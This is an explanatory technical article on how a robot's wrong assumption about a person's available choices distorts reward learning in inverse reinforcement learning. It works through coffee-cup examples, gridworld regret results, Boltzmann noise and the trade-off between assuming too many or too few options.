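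B3 doesn't always reverse the belief either. If the user can deliver 0 or 0.75 but the robot assumes the options are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the robot's belief in "keep" is 0.731. This is lower than the correct 0.953 but still above 0.5.

The argument that B2 is safer also fails when the person has only one option. Freedman and colleagues note this exception, and it applies to their supermarket example because the shopper noticed only the flashy pack. If the shopper would have preferred the cheap pack, the mismatch is B2, and the flashy pack is the worst option in C_R.

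In the coffee example, suppose the user ends up with an empty cup whatever they do. The correct belief in "keep" stays at 0.5, because the user had no choice. A robot that assumes all five levels were available arrives at 0.018, lower than any figure in the table, although the mismatch is B2.

### The same two sets can belong to different classes

Since c* depends on the true reward, knowing C_H and C_R is not always enough to tell which class a mismatch belongs to. With the lid on the cup, C_H is {0.75, 1}, but the robot assumes all five levels are available. For a user who wants to keep the coffee, this is the A2 row of the table. A user who wants to pour the coffee away can't empty the cup with the lid on, so they deliver 0.75, the least they can leave in it. Their best option, the empty cup, is in C_R but not in C_H, which makes the mismatch B2. The correct belief in "keep" is 0.269,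 but the robot's is 0.881.

The same mistake about the lid therefore makes the robot overconfident about one user and wrong about the other. The robot can't tell in advance which error it is making without knowing what the user wants, which is what it is trying to learn.

Designers can sometimes rule out classes, though. If a person teaches a robot arm by steering it with a joystick, and C_R includes everything the arm can do, C_R contains all of C_H. Any mismatch must then be A2, if the user can produce the best trajectory the arm is capable of, or B2, if they can't. An expert and a beginner who want the same thing can therefore fall into different classes, and the robot may learn the right reward from the expert and the opposite one from the beginner.

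## What the gridworld experiments found

The five classes describe how a wrong choice set can mislead a robot, but not how much harm each kind of mismatch does on average. Freedman and colleagues estimated this in a workshop paper. They generated random pairs of choice sets, simulated a person who chose from one set and a robot that assumed the other, and measured how much the mistake changed the robot's belief and behaviour.

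### The grids and the simulated person

The simulations use four gridworlds, each a map of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the upper-left corner, and the goal is in the lower-right. At each step the robot moves to one of the eight neighbouring squares, and a run ends when it reaches the goal or after 35 steps. The shortest route is 19 diagonal moves, so the robot has up to 16 steps for detours.

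The reason to take a detour is lava. Each square has an amount of lava between 0 and 1, and the reward of a path is a weighted sum:

reward = w_lava × (total lava on the path) + w_goal × (1 if it reaches the goal, otherwise 0) + w_alive × (number of steps)

The robot knows that w_goal is 2 and has to learn the other two weights. It starts with a uniform belief over a range of candidates that includes the true pair. In the paper's worked example both true weights are negative, so the person wants a short path with little lava. (The paper says that the candidates lie on a circle where w_lava + w_alive = 1. That equation describes a straight line and rules out two negative weights, so the authors presumably meant the squares of the weights.)

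For each grid, Freedman and colleagues built a master set of every path that is optimal under at least one candidate reward. They then drew C_H and C_R at random from it, making six valid pairs for each class on each grid, or 24 per class. They discarded duplicates and any pair in which C_R did not contain the person's choice.

In each run, the simulated person gives one demonstration, the best path in C_H under the true reward. The robot interprets it with the Boltzmann formula twice, once using C_H and once using C_R, to form two beliefs. For each belief, it plans the path with the highest expected reward. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this is the same as averaging each weight over the belief and planning with the averages.

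### Two ways to measure the damage

Entropy measures how spread out a belief is. It is zero if the robot is certain of one reward and highest if every candidate is equally likely. The *entropy change* is the entropy of the belief formed with C_H minus the entropy of the belief formed with C_R, so a positive value means the wrong set made the robot overconfident. In the A2 row of the coffee table, for example, the robot's belief in "keep" was 0.982 when it should have been 0.731, an entropy change of +0.49 in natural-log units.

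*Regret* measures the effect on behaviour as the true reward of the path planned with C_H minus the true reward of the path planned with C_R. Freedman and colleagues point out that regret can be negative, because the comparison is with a robot that knows the right choice set, not one that knows the true reward. After a single demonstration, that robot is still uncertain about the true reward, and a wrong choice set can by chance move the robot's belief closer to it.

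For the same reason, a regret of zero doesn't mean the robot behaved well. Both robots may have planned the ideal path, or both may have walked through the same lava.

### The results

The typical mismatch had no effect on behaviour. The median regret was 0 in all five classes, which Freedman and colleagues attribute to shifts in belief that were usually too small to change the robot's plan. This makes sense in a gridworld, where the robot chooses from a limited number of paths and slightly different weights often lead to the same one. The averages, however, differed a lot:

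| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.11 | 1.17 |
| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.00 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.00 | 24.73 |

B3's mean is nine times B2's, and its worst run is fifteen times as bad as B2's worst. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 2, and the robot in B3's worst run lost more than twelve times that amount.

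That run, the worst of the 24 in B3, accounts for half of their total regret of about 49.4. Without it, the mean would be 1.07. The reported standard deviation is too large for one bad run to explain, so at least one other run must have had a regret above 11. The B3 mean therefore combines many runs in which the wrong set had little or no effect with a few in which it led to very high regret.

Entropy change followed a different pattern, with a mean of +0.256 for A1 and −0.256 for A2, so leaving options out tended to make the robot overconfident and adding options tended to make it underconfident. (Jonnavittula and Losey derive the opposite for people who choose perfectly and robots that assume they do.) The median was also positive for A3 and negative for B2. B3 showed no clear tendency, and the middle half of its results overlapped with that of every other class.

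Entropy change was therefore a poor guide to regret. A2 robots were less certain than they should have been, yet they earned slightly more reward on average than robots with the right set. B3 caused by far the most regret but had no distinctive effect on confidence. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, but the robot acts on the belief's average, so a wide belief centred near the truth can produce a better path than a narrow one centred elsewhere.

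### Why A1 and A2 are mirror images

The figures for A1 and A2 are equal in size and opposite in sign. Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why, and it leads to their claim that misspecification can be neutral on average.

The theorem is that the expected regret is zero if two assumptions about the choice sets hold. The first is that the process that generates pairs of sets is symmetric, meaning that for any sets X and Y, the person is as likely to have X while the robot assumes Y as the reverse. The second is that the person would choose the same option from either set in a pair.

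The proof is short. Let R(C, c) be the true reward the robot earns if it observes option c, interprets it as a choice from C, and acts on the resulting belief. Suppose the person would choose c from both X and Y. If the person has X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is

R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

If the sets are the other way round, the regret is

R(Y, c) − R(X, c)

These add up to zero, and the two situations are equally likely, so they cancel in the average. Every pair of sets has such a partner, so the overall average is zero. The same argument works for entropy change or any other measure that changes sign when the sets swap places.

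The second assumption holds in the A classes because c* is in both sets and a perfect chooser picks it from either. Swapping the sets turns an A1 pair into an A2 pair, as in the coffee table, so the robot gains in the A2 pair whatever it loses in the A1 pair.

The theorem implies more about A3 than the paper states. Swapping the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, so if the random draw treats the two sets alike, the expected regret within A3 alone is zero. The measured mean of −0.001 fits this well. The expected entropy change within A3 should also be zero, but Freedman and colleagues interpret its positive median as a tendency towards overconfidence. If the draw was symmetric, that tendency is probably due to chance, since there are only 24 pairs.

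The theorem doesn't cover the B classes. In these classes, the person lacks c*, so they would choose differently if they had the robot's choice set, which violates the theorem's second assumption.

### When the errors do not cancel

The theorem's first assumption is that a robot is as likely to underestimate a person's options as to overestimate them. Robots in practice do not meet this assumption. Jonnavittula and Losey note that inverse reinforcement learning traditionally assumes the person could have demonstrated any feasible trajectory. A robot built this way often assumes the person had more options than they did and rarely assumes fewer, so the swapped pairs that should cancel its errors hardly ever occur.

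Overestimating a person's choice set doesn't have to be bad for the robot. The mismatch is A2 if the person can produce the best path and B2 if they can't. The measured regret was slightly negative in A2, which is part of the reason for the paper's advice to assume a large set, but the mean regret in B2 was 0.228. If both means are taken at face value, a robot that always overestimates people has positive average regret once more than about 15% of its mismatches are B2. The share of B2 mismatches could be much higher for the inexperienced and disabled users Jonnavittula and Losey have in mind.

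Even if the assumption held, the errors would cancel only over many mismatches, which doesn't help a person whose one robot has misjudged them. The standard deviation of regret in A1 and A2 was 0.49, about twelve times the size of the mean, so individual robots gained or lost far more than the average.

### How a robot learns to like lava

The large losses in B3 come from runs in which the person's choice looks bad compared with all the other options the robot thinks they had. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a person who has only two paths, both poor, and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava.

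The robot first gets a B2 set, which contains both of these paths and a few others. It correctly infers that the person dislikes lava. But some of the added paths are shorter and cross the same amount of lava, so the robot also wrongly infers that the person likes long paths.

The robot then gets a B3 set in which the chosen path is both the longest and the one with the most lava. It now concludes that the person likes long paths and lava, when in fact the person dislikes both.

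An invented example with round numbers shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the person can take 30 steps through 6 units of lava or 30 steps through 8, and takes the first. The B2 set adds a path of 20 steps through 6 units. The B3 set has the chosen path, the 20-step path through 6 units, and another 20-step path through only 2 units, but it leaves out the path through 8 units. All the paths reach the goal, so the goal's reward cancels. There are four equally likely candidate rewards, in which each unit of lava and each step either adds 1 or subtracts 1, and β is 0.2. The robot's beliefs are then:

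| What the person wants | Using C_H | Using the B2 set | Using the B3 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little lava, short path (true) | 0.299 | 0.096 | 0.024 |
| Little lava, long path | 0.299 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Much lava, short path | 0.201 | 0.088 | 0.052 |
| Much lava, long path | 0.201 | 0.332 | 0.504 |

With the person's real set, the robot learns a little about lava and nothing about length, since both paths have the same number of steps. The B2 set includes a 20-step path, so the robot infers that the person passed up a shorter route and becomes fairly sure that they like long ones. It still leans towards "little lava" because the person avoided the path through 8 units. The B3 set leaves out the 8-unit path, which was the only evidence that the person avoids lava, and adds one with less lava that the person seems to have rejected, so the most likely candidate becomes the exact opposite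 of the true one.

A robot that acts on this one mistaken inference can lose many times more reward than it would by failing to reach the goal. If it gives lava and path length positive weights, every step seems to earn a reward and every step in lava seems to earn more, so it has a reason to stay in the lava for as many of the 35 steps as it can. The true reward penalizes each of those steps.

### A person who only considers paths to the goal

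The main experiment used random choice sets. Freedman and colleagues also built a fifth grid to show how a mismatch might arise from a plausible human habit. People often use "goal" to mean the place where something ends, so the simulated person considers only paths that finish at the goal square. The robot treats the goal as one feature of the map among others, and assumes that the person considered every path that is optimal under some candidate reward.

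The robot's choice set contains a path that avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal. The person never thinks of this path, and gives a long demonstration that goes through lava before it reaches the goal. The robot assumes the person considered the lava-free path and rejected it, so its belief about the reward is badly wrong. The entropy change was −0.614 and the regret was 0.666, a third of what the goal is worth.

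The paper doesn't classify this case, but it appears to be B2, since the robot's set includes all of the person's paths and also one the person would have preferred. The regret of 0.666 is higher than the B2 average but well within the range the random sets produced.

The negative entropy change means that the robot was less confident than it should have been, and it still did worse than a robot with the right choice set. A designer who checked only for overconfidence would have missed the problem.

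This experiment is weak evidence about people, though. It is a single run on a grid built for the purpose, and the authors based the habit on their intuition about the word "goal" without testing whether people behave this way. The experiment shows that one wrongly assumed option can matter, but not how often it does.

### How much the numbers can support

With 24 pairs per class, chance could account for much of the difference between the averages. Freedman and colleagues report standard deviations but no standard errors, which measure how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual calculation for tests of language models: divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of observations, and take 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean as a 95% confidence interval. Applied to the gridworld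 results, this gives:

| Measure | Mean | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy change, A1 | 0.256 | 0.05 | 0.17 to 0.35 |
| Regret, A2 | −0.04 | 0.10 | −0.24 to 0.16 |
| Regret, A3 | −0.001 | 0.12 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| Regret, B2 | 0.228 | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.48 |
| Regret, B3 | 2.059 | 1.30 | −0.49 to 4.61 |

Only the entropy change is clearly different from zero. The claim that an A2 mismatch tends to help the robot is based on a difference less than half its standard error. B3's mean is much larger than B2's, but the difference of 1.83 has a standard error of 1.31, so these averages alone don't establish that B3 is worse.

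The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table suggests. The 24 pairs come from only four grids, and pairs on the same grid share a map and a master set. Miller shows that ignoring such grouping can make standard errors too small, by a factor of three in one of his examples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) finds that intervals of this type are usually too narrow when there are few observations. The B3 results are especially unsuitable for such intervals because a few extreme values determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

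The number of independent observations is also unclear. The printed formula for regret averages over the four grids, which would leave six values per class, but the paper's plot gives 24. If there were only six, the standard errors for regret would be twice as large. The A1 and A2 results also match to the last printed digit, which would be almost impossible if the authors had drawn the pairs for each class separately. They probably used the same pairs with the sets swapped, in which case the two classes are one experiment counted twice.

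The case that B3 is dangerous is stronger than its confidence interval suggests, because it doesn't depend on the average. The worst-case argument shows how a robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants, and at least two simulated B3 runs had losses far larger than any in A3 or B2. The simulations can't establish how often such losses would occur in other settings.

That frequency depends on how people's choice sets come about, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing them at random is unrealistic. The master set contains only paths that are ideal under some candidate reward, including rewards that favour lava, so a random draw can leave a person who hates lava with only paths that suit someone who loves it. Real limitations are unlikely to work like that. The joystick user who spills coffee has lost the most skilful options and kept the clumsy ones. Many clumsy paths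 aren't ideal under any candidate reward, so the master set leaves them out. Freedman and colleagues also don't report how large the sets were, which matters because a small C_R is more likely to contain nothing worse than the person's choice.

The task is also simple. The robot has two unknown weights, knows the goal's value, and starts with the true reward among its candidates. It sees only one demonstration, so the experiment doesn't measure errors that build up over several. The authors planned to test more realistic environments and choice sets based on actual human biases. Two years later, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cited their study and noted that there had been little research on the subject.

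In every experiment, the robot's model of how the person chooses is also wrong. The simulated person always picks the best path available, but the robot uses the Boltzmann formula, which allows for mistakes at any finite β. The robot therefore underestimates how reliable the person is even when it has the right choice set, and the "correct" belief used as the benchmark is less informed than it could be. This may account for some of the negative regrets, because a less informed benchmark is easier to beat. The paper doesn't give the value of β, so the size of the effect is unknown. The direction of the error may also matter. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating a person's rationality can harm reward inference, which cannot happen here because the simulated person chooses perfectly.

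## When the person's choices are noisy

The simulated person in Freedman and colleagues' experiments always picks the best option they have. Real people make mistakes, and a joystick user who can deliver a full cup will sometimes spill part of it. In the coffee calculations below, the person follows the Boltzmann formula with a β of 4. Unless stated otherwise, the robot knows this value, so its only mistake is about the choice set.

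### A missing best option can go unnoticed

Freedman and colleagues set aside the case in which c* is in C_H but not in C_R, because a perfect chooser would pick c* and expose the error. A noisy person might not. Suppose a user wants to keep the coffee and can manage all five levels, but the robot's set leaves out the full cup. The user's choices have these probabilities:

| Share of coffee left | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
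|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.086 | 0.234 | 0.636 |

The user delivers a full cup 64% of the time, so one choice fails to reveal the error with probability 0.36. Three independent choices all fail to reveal it with probability 0.05.

The error stays hidden for longer if the person is noisier or has more options. With a β of 1, it is still hidden after one choice with probability 0.69 and after three with probability 0.33. If β is 4 and the user can leave any whole percentage of the coffee in the cup, they leave the cup completely full only 4% of the time, and the error is still hidden after three choices with probability 0.88. A robot arm's trajectories are more like this fine scale. When options are this close together, the best one is hard to spot, but it is also barely better than the next one, so leaving it out matters less.

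While the error is hidden, it makes the robot overestimate the probability of "keep". Without the full cup, the midpoint of the robot's set is 0.375 instead of 0.5, which adds 1 to the log-odds of "keep" for each choice. If the user chooses a cup three quarters full, the robot's belief in "keep" is 0.953 instead of 0.881. A half-full cup should leave the belief at 0.5, but it rises to 0.731 because the robot's set omits the full cup that the user passed up.

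### Noise in the five classes

Noise also changes the five classes that Freedman and colleagues kept. The table below uses the sets from the earlier table of coffee examples, with a user who wants to keep the coffee. The last two columns give how much one choice adds, on average, to the log-odds of "keep". For the robot's set, the average covers only the choices in C_R.

| Class | C_H | C_R | Chance that a choice is outside C_R | Average using C_H | Average using C_R |
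|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | All five levels | 0.75, 1 | 13% | +2.90 | +0.46 |
| A2 | 0.75, 1 | All five levels | 0 | +0.46 | +3.46 |
| A3 | 0.5, 1 | 0, 1 | 12% | +1.52 | +4.00 |
| B2 | 0, 0.25 | All five levels | 0 | +0.46 | −2.54 |
| B3 | 0, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 27% | +0.46 | −3.00 |

In A1, A3 and B3, the robot's set leaves out something the person can do. A perfect chooser would never pick the missing option in these examples, but a noisy one sometimes does, which shows the robot that its set is wrong. In the A1 row, this has an even chance of happening within five choices. In A2 and B2, C_R contains everything the person can do, so no choice can fall outside it. B2 is therefore the only harmful class in which no single choice can show that the robot's set is wrong.

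Exposing an error doesn't necessarily fix it. If the B3 user empties the cup and the robot just adds that level to C_R, the mismatch becomes B2. Slips can also take a long time to appear when the missing options are bad. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can tilt a mug or flip it over, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1 and a β of 5. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the user has ever flipped the mug is at most 29%.

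Noise also makes the A classes less safe. With two candidate rewards, an A mismatch could not reverse the robot's belief, but that relied on the person picking c*. Any noisy person can mislead a robot with one bad choice, even if the robot has the right set. The larger problem is that an A mismatch can mislead it on average. Suppose a user who wants to keep the coffee can leave 0, 0.25 or 1 in the cup, while the robot assumes all five levels are available, which is an A2 mismatch. If β is only 0.25, the user picks the two low levels so often that the average cup is 46% full, below the midpoint of the robot's set. After a hundred choices, the log-odds of "keep" are −1.9 on average, when the right set would give +2.3.

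Freedman and colleagues' theorem that expected regret is zero does not apply here either, because it requires the person to choose the same option from both sets, and a noisy person will often choose differently. If the two sets are swapped, the errors in the log-odds still cancel because they don't depend on the choice, but the regrets need not cancel because the robot can be learning from a different choice in each case.

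### More choices do not average the error away

More feedback helps against noise, because the person's mistakes in opposite directions balance out, but a wrong choice set still shifts the robot's log-odds by the same amount with each piece of feedback.

In the B2 row, the user picks 0.25 about 73% of the time and 0 about 27% of the time. With the right set, each choice of 0.25 adds 1 and each choice of 0 subtracts 1, so the average is +0.46 and the robot gradually learns that the user wants to keep the coffee. With all five levels in C_R, these values drop by 3, to −2 and −4, so both choices count against what the user wants.

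After ten choices, the average log-odds with the robot's choice set are −25, which makes the robot almost certain, at odds of about 100 billion to 1, that the user wants to spill the coffee. With the right choice set, the average would be +4.6, and the robot would favour "keep" by about 100 to 1.

In general, a robot that keeps updating becomes nearly certain of the candidate that gives the person's choices the highest average log-probability under C_R. If the robot assumes all five levels are available, "spill" explains the limited user's low cups so well that the robot has little reason to suspect that its choice set is wrong.

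Repetition can still help in B2 if the user can leave 0 or 0.75, as in the earlier example. Even with noise, each of that user's choices adds 1.7 on average, compared with 2.7 with the right set.

A mismatch can keep affecting the robot's belief after it ends. Suppose the limited user gives ten demonstrations, then practises until they can manage every level. The robot's choice set is now correct, and each new demonstration adds 2.9 on average, but it still takes about nine of them to bring the belief back to where it started.

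### When inability looks like noise

A robot that sees a user spill most of the coffee could decide that the user is unreliable and lower β. But the Boltzmann formula describes somebody who has a full cup among their options and fails to pick it, and the limited user doesn't have that option. Lowering β can still seem reasonable because people who try to keep the coffee and fail look like people who choose badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) even describes Boltzmann rationality as a model of an inability to optimise the true reward.

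If the robot assumes all five levels and the user leaves 0.25, the log-odds of "keep" change by

2β(0.25 − 0.5) = −β/2

This is negative for every β above zero. The belief in "keep" is 0.119 at β = 4, 0.378 at β = 1 and 0.488 at β = 0.1. At β = 0 it returns to 0.5, because the robot ignores the user. Lowering β weakens the wrong belief but never reverses it, and even a weak error becomes large with enough repetitions. At β = 0.1, the log-odds reach −2 after 40 such cups. Lowering β only for feedback that looks biased, as Horter and colleagues propose, doesn't help if all of a user's feedback points the wrong way under the assumed choice set.

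A negative β would reverse the direction. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) estimates the rewards together with a separate β for each person who compares pairs of items. Its scale runs from 1 for someone who follows the standard choice model, through 0 for someone who answers at random, to −1 for an "adversarial" worker who tends to pick the worse item. This scale makes sense when everyone sees the same two items.

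This idea fails for the coffee user. Suppose the robot asks the limited user to keep the coffee, watches many attempts, and finds the β that fits best with all five levels in C_R. The average cup is 18% full, while random choices would average 50%, so the best fit is about −3.2. With a negative β, the robot in effect treats a careful user with poor control as someone deliberately doing the opposite of what it asked.

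With this β, if the robot later sees a cup with 0.25 left in it, its belief in "keep" is 0.83, which happens to be right. But the same user will sometimes want to empty the cup. They will then usually leave nothing in it, and the robot will be 96% sure that they wanted to keep the coffee. This user leaves little coffee in the cup whatever they want, so changing the sign of β only changes which of their wishes the robot gets wrong.

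Allowing for noise protects against some other errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate that a model of perfect choice is not robust to any misspecification, while the Boltzmann model is robust to a range of specific ones. The coffee example shows that this range does not include every mistake about the choice set.

### What noise reveals when the model is right

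Noise in a person's choices can help the robot learn how much they prefer one option to another. Suppose the user can leave either 0.75 or 1 in the cup, and the robot is unsure whether they value coffee at the usual rate or twice that. A perfect chooser would deliver a full cup every time at either rate, so the robot could never learn which rate is correct. With a β of 4, a noisy user delivers a full cup 73% of the time at the usual rate and 88% at the double rate. If the usual rate is correct, the robot will favour it by 20 to 1 after about 36 choices on average.

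Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove a general version of this. In their proof, a person chooses between an action worth 0 and an action with an unknown positive reward. A perfect chooser always takes the second action, so the choice doesn't reveal how large the reward is. A Boltzmann chooser takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × reward)), which is different for every reward, so the probability identifies the reward exactly. The proof assumes the robot knows this probability. A robot that has to estimate it from a few choices learns much less, especially about large rewards, where the probabilities are all close to 1.

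The robot also needs the value of β. The formula contains only the product of β and the reward, so a user who delivers a full cup 88% of the time might value coffee twice as much or be twice as reliable. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) addresses this problem when learning people's costs from comparisons. Its method first recovers each person's costs multiplied by their β, so it has to estimate β separately and divide it out.

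A wrong choice set distorts this information too. For example, the user delivers a full cup 73% of the time because a lid stops them from spilling more than a quarter. A robot that assumes all five levels are available infers a stronger preference from the absence of serious mistakes. After about 80 choices, it favours the double rate by 20 to 1, even though the mismatch is A2 and the robot is right that the user wants to keep the coffee.

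Chan and colleagues also tested how much imperfect choices can reveal. They generated 20 small random environments with ten states and two actions, and simulated people who were either noisy or biased in one of several ways, such as being too optimistic or caring too much about the near future. The robot knew exactly how each person deviated and had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. For every type of deviation except one modelled on loss aversion, the robot learned more in at least one setting than it did from a perfect chooser. The best setting for noise was β = 10.

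Many other settings made learning worse, however. The researchers used the results to pick the best setting for each type, then compared those settings statistically with perfect choice on the same data. The experiment therefore shows that some imperfections help a robot that models them correctly, but not that a typical person's imperfections do.

### Studies of a misjudged β

Robots rarely know β, and several studies have measured what happens when they get it wrong. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues argue that it is safer to guess too low than too high. Their main reason is a bound. If the person's choice falls short of the best option by some amount of true reward, then

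P(c_H | true reward) ≤ exp(−β × shortfall)

The higher the robot sets β, the less probability it can assign to the true reward after the person makes a mistake. The same bound applies in the B classes, where C_R contains something better than c_H and the robot interprets the person's limits as a mistake. In the B2 row, the shortfall is 0.75 and β is 4, so the probability of the user's choice under "keep" can be at most 0.05, and it is actually 0.03.

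The other half of their argument is weaker. They claim that if the person chooses perfectly, the true reward is always among the candidates that best explain the choice, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof leaves out the normalising sum Z. In the coffee example, doubling the value of coffee in the true reward makes a full cup more probable, so the true reward isn't the best explanation.

Ghosal and colleagues fit β to real behaviour by telling the person which reward to pursue and then finding the β that best explains the person's behaviour. They tested this in 10 by 10 gridworlds with tiles of four colours, each worth a different reward. The robot fitted β to five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then used five more to infer an unknown reward. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible behaviour and 1 is random behaviour. With simulated people who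 had two biases at once, regret was 0.37 when the robot used a default β of 1, 0.11 when it fitted β, and 0.05 when it knew the biases exactly. Fitting gave no improvement for people who were too optimistic or too pessimistic about what would happen.

They also ran a user study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Demonstrating was deliberately hard because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001). These tests treat the 35 trials as independent, although the trials come from only seven people.

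The study doesn't separate noise from inability. Some participants may have been unable to steer the best path at that speed, in which case the fitted β reflects a smaller choice set. The fit also depends on Z, so an error in the assumed choice set causes an error in β. If a robot calibrates on the coffee user with the lid and assumes all five levels are available, it will estimate a β of about 6.2 instead of 4. With the limited user, it will estimate a β of 0 if it doesn't allow negative values.

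One of the paper's results does concern the choice set, but in a case where the robot knows that set correctly. When the person's choices are very noisy, the robot can learn more from comparisons than from demonstrations, even at the same β. A noisy demonstrator chooses from many options, most of which may reveal little, while a comparison can offer just the two that reveal most.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) tested much larger errors in β. Its method learns one reward function from four kinds of simulated feedback: comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and signals to stop. In one test, the simulated person answered comparisons with a β of 0.01 while the robot assumed 5. In another, the person gave demonstrations with a β of 0.1 while the robot assumed 10. The choice sets were correct. The table shows scores before and after the person became this noisy. A score of 100 is about the best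 possible behaviour, and 0 is random behaviour.

| Robot learns from | Noisier than assumed | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 80 → 20 | 78 → 43 |
| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 95 → 10 | 47 → 43 |
| All four kinds | Comparisons | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 | 95 → 92 |
| All four kinds | Demonstrations | 100 → 38 | 100 → 50 | 95 → 73 |

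The other kinds of feedback made up for bad comparisons but not for bad demonstrations, even though the robot had 64 comparisons on each grid and only one demonstration. Each step of a demonstration counts as a separate choice, and with an assumed β of 10, the robot treats nearly random steps as if an expert had chosen them.

The drops reflect the noise in the person's choices as well as the robot's wrong β. At a β of 0.01, the person chooses almost at random, so even a robot that knew the right value would learn almost nothing from the comparisons. Baur and colleagues don't report how such a robot would do. Each score is also an average of only ten runs, with standard errors of up to 17 points.

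A person can also deviate in ways that no value of β describes. Chan and colleagues found that a robot that treated biased people as merely noisy, with a β of 10, could end up with a worse belief than the one it started with. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed only noise.

One of Chan and colleagues' examples resembles a choice set error, although these results are formally about how people choose. A simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without considering a more distant one. The robot assumes that the person weighed up both and infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one. As with the shopper who noticed only one pack of peanuts, a robot that left the distant reward out of C_R would not draw that conclusion.

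## Whether to assume too many options or too few

Designers who can't find out exactly what a person could have done can still choose whether to assume too many options or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large C_R, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one, close to what the person demonstrated.

The argument for a large set comes from the five classes of mismatch. If designers add options until C_R contains all of C_H, B3 can no longer occur, and B3 had the highest average regret in the gridworlds. A2, where average regret was slightly negative, becomes more likely. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that a large C_R "may lead to more benign misspecification", and leave testing this to future work. But if the added options include one that the person would have preferred and could not produce, the mismatch is B2, where average regret was positive.

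Users of assistive robots, such as wheelchair-mounted arms, differ widely in what they can do. Jonnavittula and Losey argue that expecting the same demonstrations from everyone is unfair, and that a robot should compare a demonstration only with alternatives that are similar to it or simpler.

### The worst case on each side

Jonnavittula and Losey compare an overestimating robot, whose C_R contains all of C_H, with an underestimating one, whose C_R lies inside C_H. For the analysis, they assume that the person always picks their best option and that the robot interprets the choice that way (β is infinite). They also assume that C_R includes the demonstration and that no two trajectories earn the same reward. The robot then keeps a candidate reward only if the demonstration scores highest in C_R under that reward.

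Their Proposition 2 is that an overestimating robot can learn the wrong reward. If C_R contains a trajectory that the person would have preferred but could not produce, the robot rules out the true reward. If exactly one other candidate reward ranks the demonstration first, the robot becomes certain of that candidate. For example, a user might be unable to avoid emptying the coffee cup. A robot that assumes all five levels are available to that user will become convinced that they want the coffee spilled.

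In the worst case, an underestimating robot learns nothing (Proposition 3). The smallest possible C_R contains only the demonstration, so every candidate reward ranks it first and the robot's belief doesn't change. For example, when an expert delivers a full cup, this robot doesn't learn that the expert wanted to keep the coffee, which it would have learned using the correct set.

Learning nothing is less serious than wrongly ruling out a reward, because the robot can still collect evidence with a better C_R but cannot recover a reward it has ruled out.

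Under these assumptions, any mismatch for the underestimating robot falls in class A1, so the robot does not rule out the true reward. For the overestimating robot, a mismatch falls in A2 if the person can produce the best option and in B2 if they can't.

Jonnavittula and Losey call a robot *risk-seeking* if it is more confident, meaning its belief has lower entropy, than it would be with C_H, and *risk-averse* if it is less confident. In Proposition 1, they claim that overestimating C_H makes a robot risk-seeking and underestimating it makes a robot risk-averse. They reason that extra options can only eliminate candidate rewards, while missing options can only leave more of them in place.

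This also requires the candidates to start out equally likely. Suppose instead that a robot gives one candidate a probability of 90% and two others 5% each. If an extra option eliminates the favourite, the other two go to 50% each and the entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.69. The overestimating robot is then less certain than before, even though it has fewer candidates left.

### Building a small set from a demonstration

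To use a small C_R, the robot needs to know which options to put in it. It could include only what the person has already demonstrated, but people who are trying to teach a task well rarely show their worse options, as the example of the flipped mug illustrated. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore generate alternatives from the demonstrations, in three ways:

- **Noise.** The robot deforms the trajectory slightly, as if the user had pressed the joystick the wrong way for a moment.
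- **Sparser inputs.** The robot looks for a similar trajectory that takes less input from the user.
- **Steadier inputs.** The robot looks for a similar trajectory in which the user changes the input less often or less sharply.

The second and third are small optimisation problems. If ξ is the demonstration, U a sequence of joystick inputs and g(U) the trajectory those inputs produce, the robot finds the sparser alternative by minimising

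‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ · ‖U‖₁²

The first term keeps the new trajectory close to the demonstration, and the second penalises the total size of the inputs. The weight λ sets how much similarity the robot gives up for simplicity. For the steadier alternative, the second term becomes λ times the sum of the squared changes between consecutive inputs.

The algorithm first puts all the demonstrations in C_R, then generates an alternative from each and adds the alternatives to C_R. It then applies the usual Boltzmann update. The resulting belief depends on how the demonstrations compare with what the user might have done with less care.

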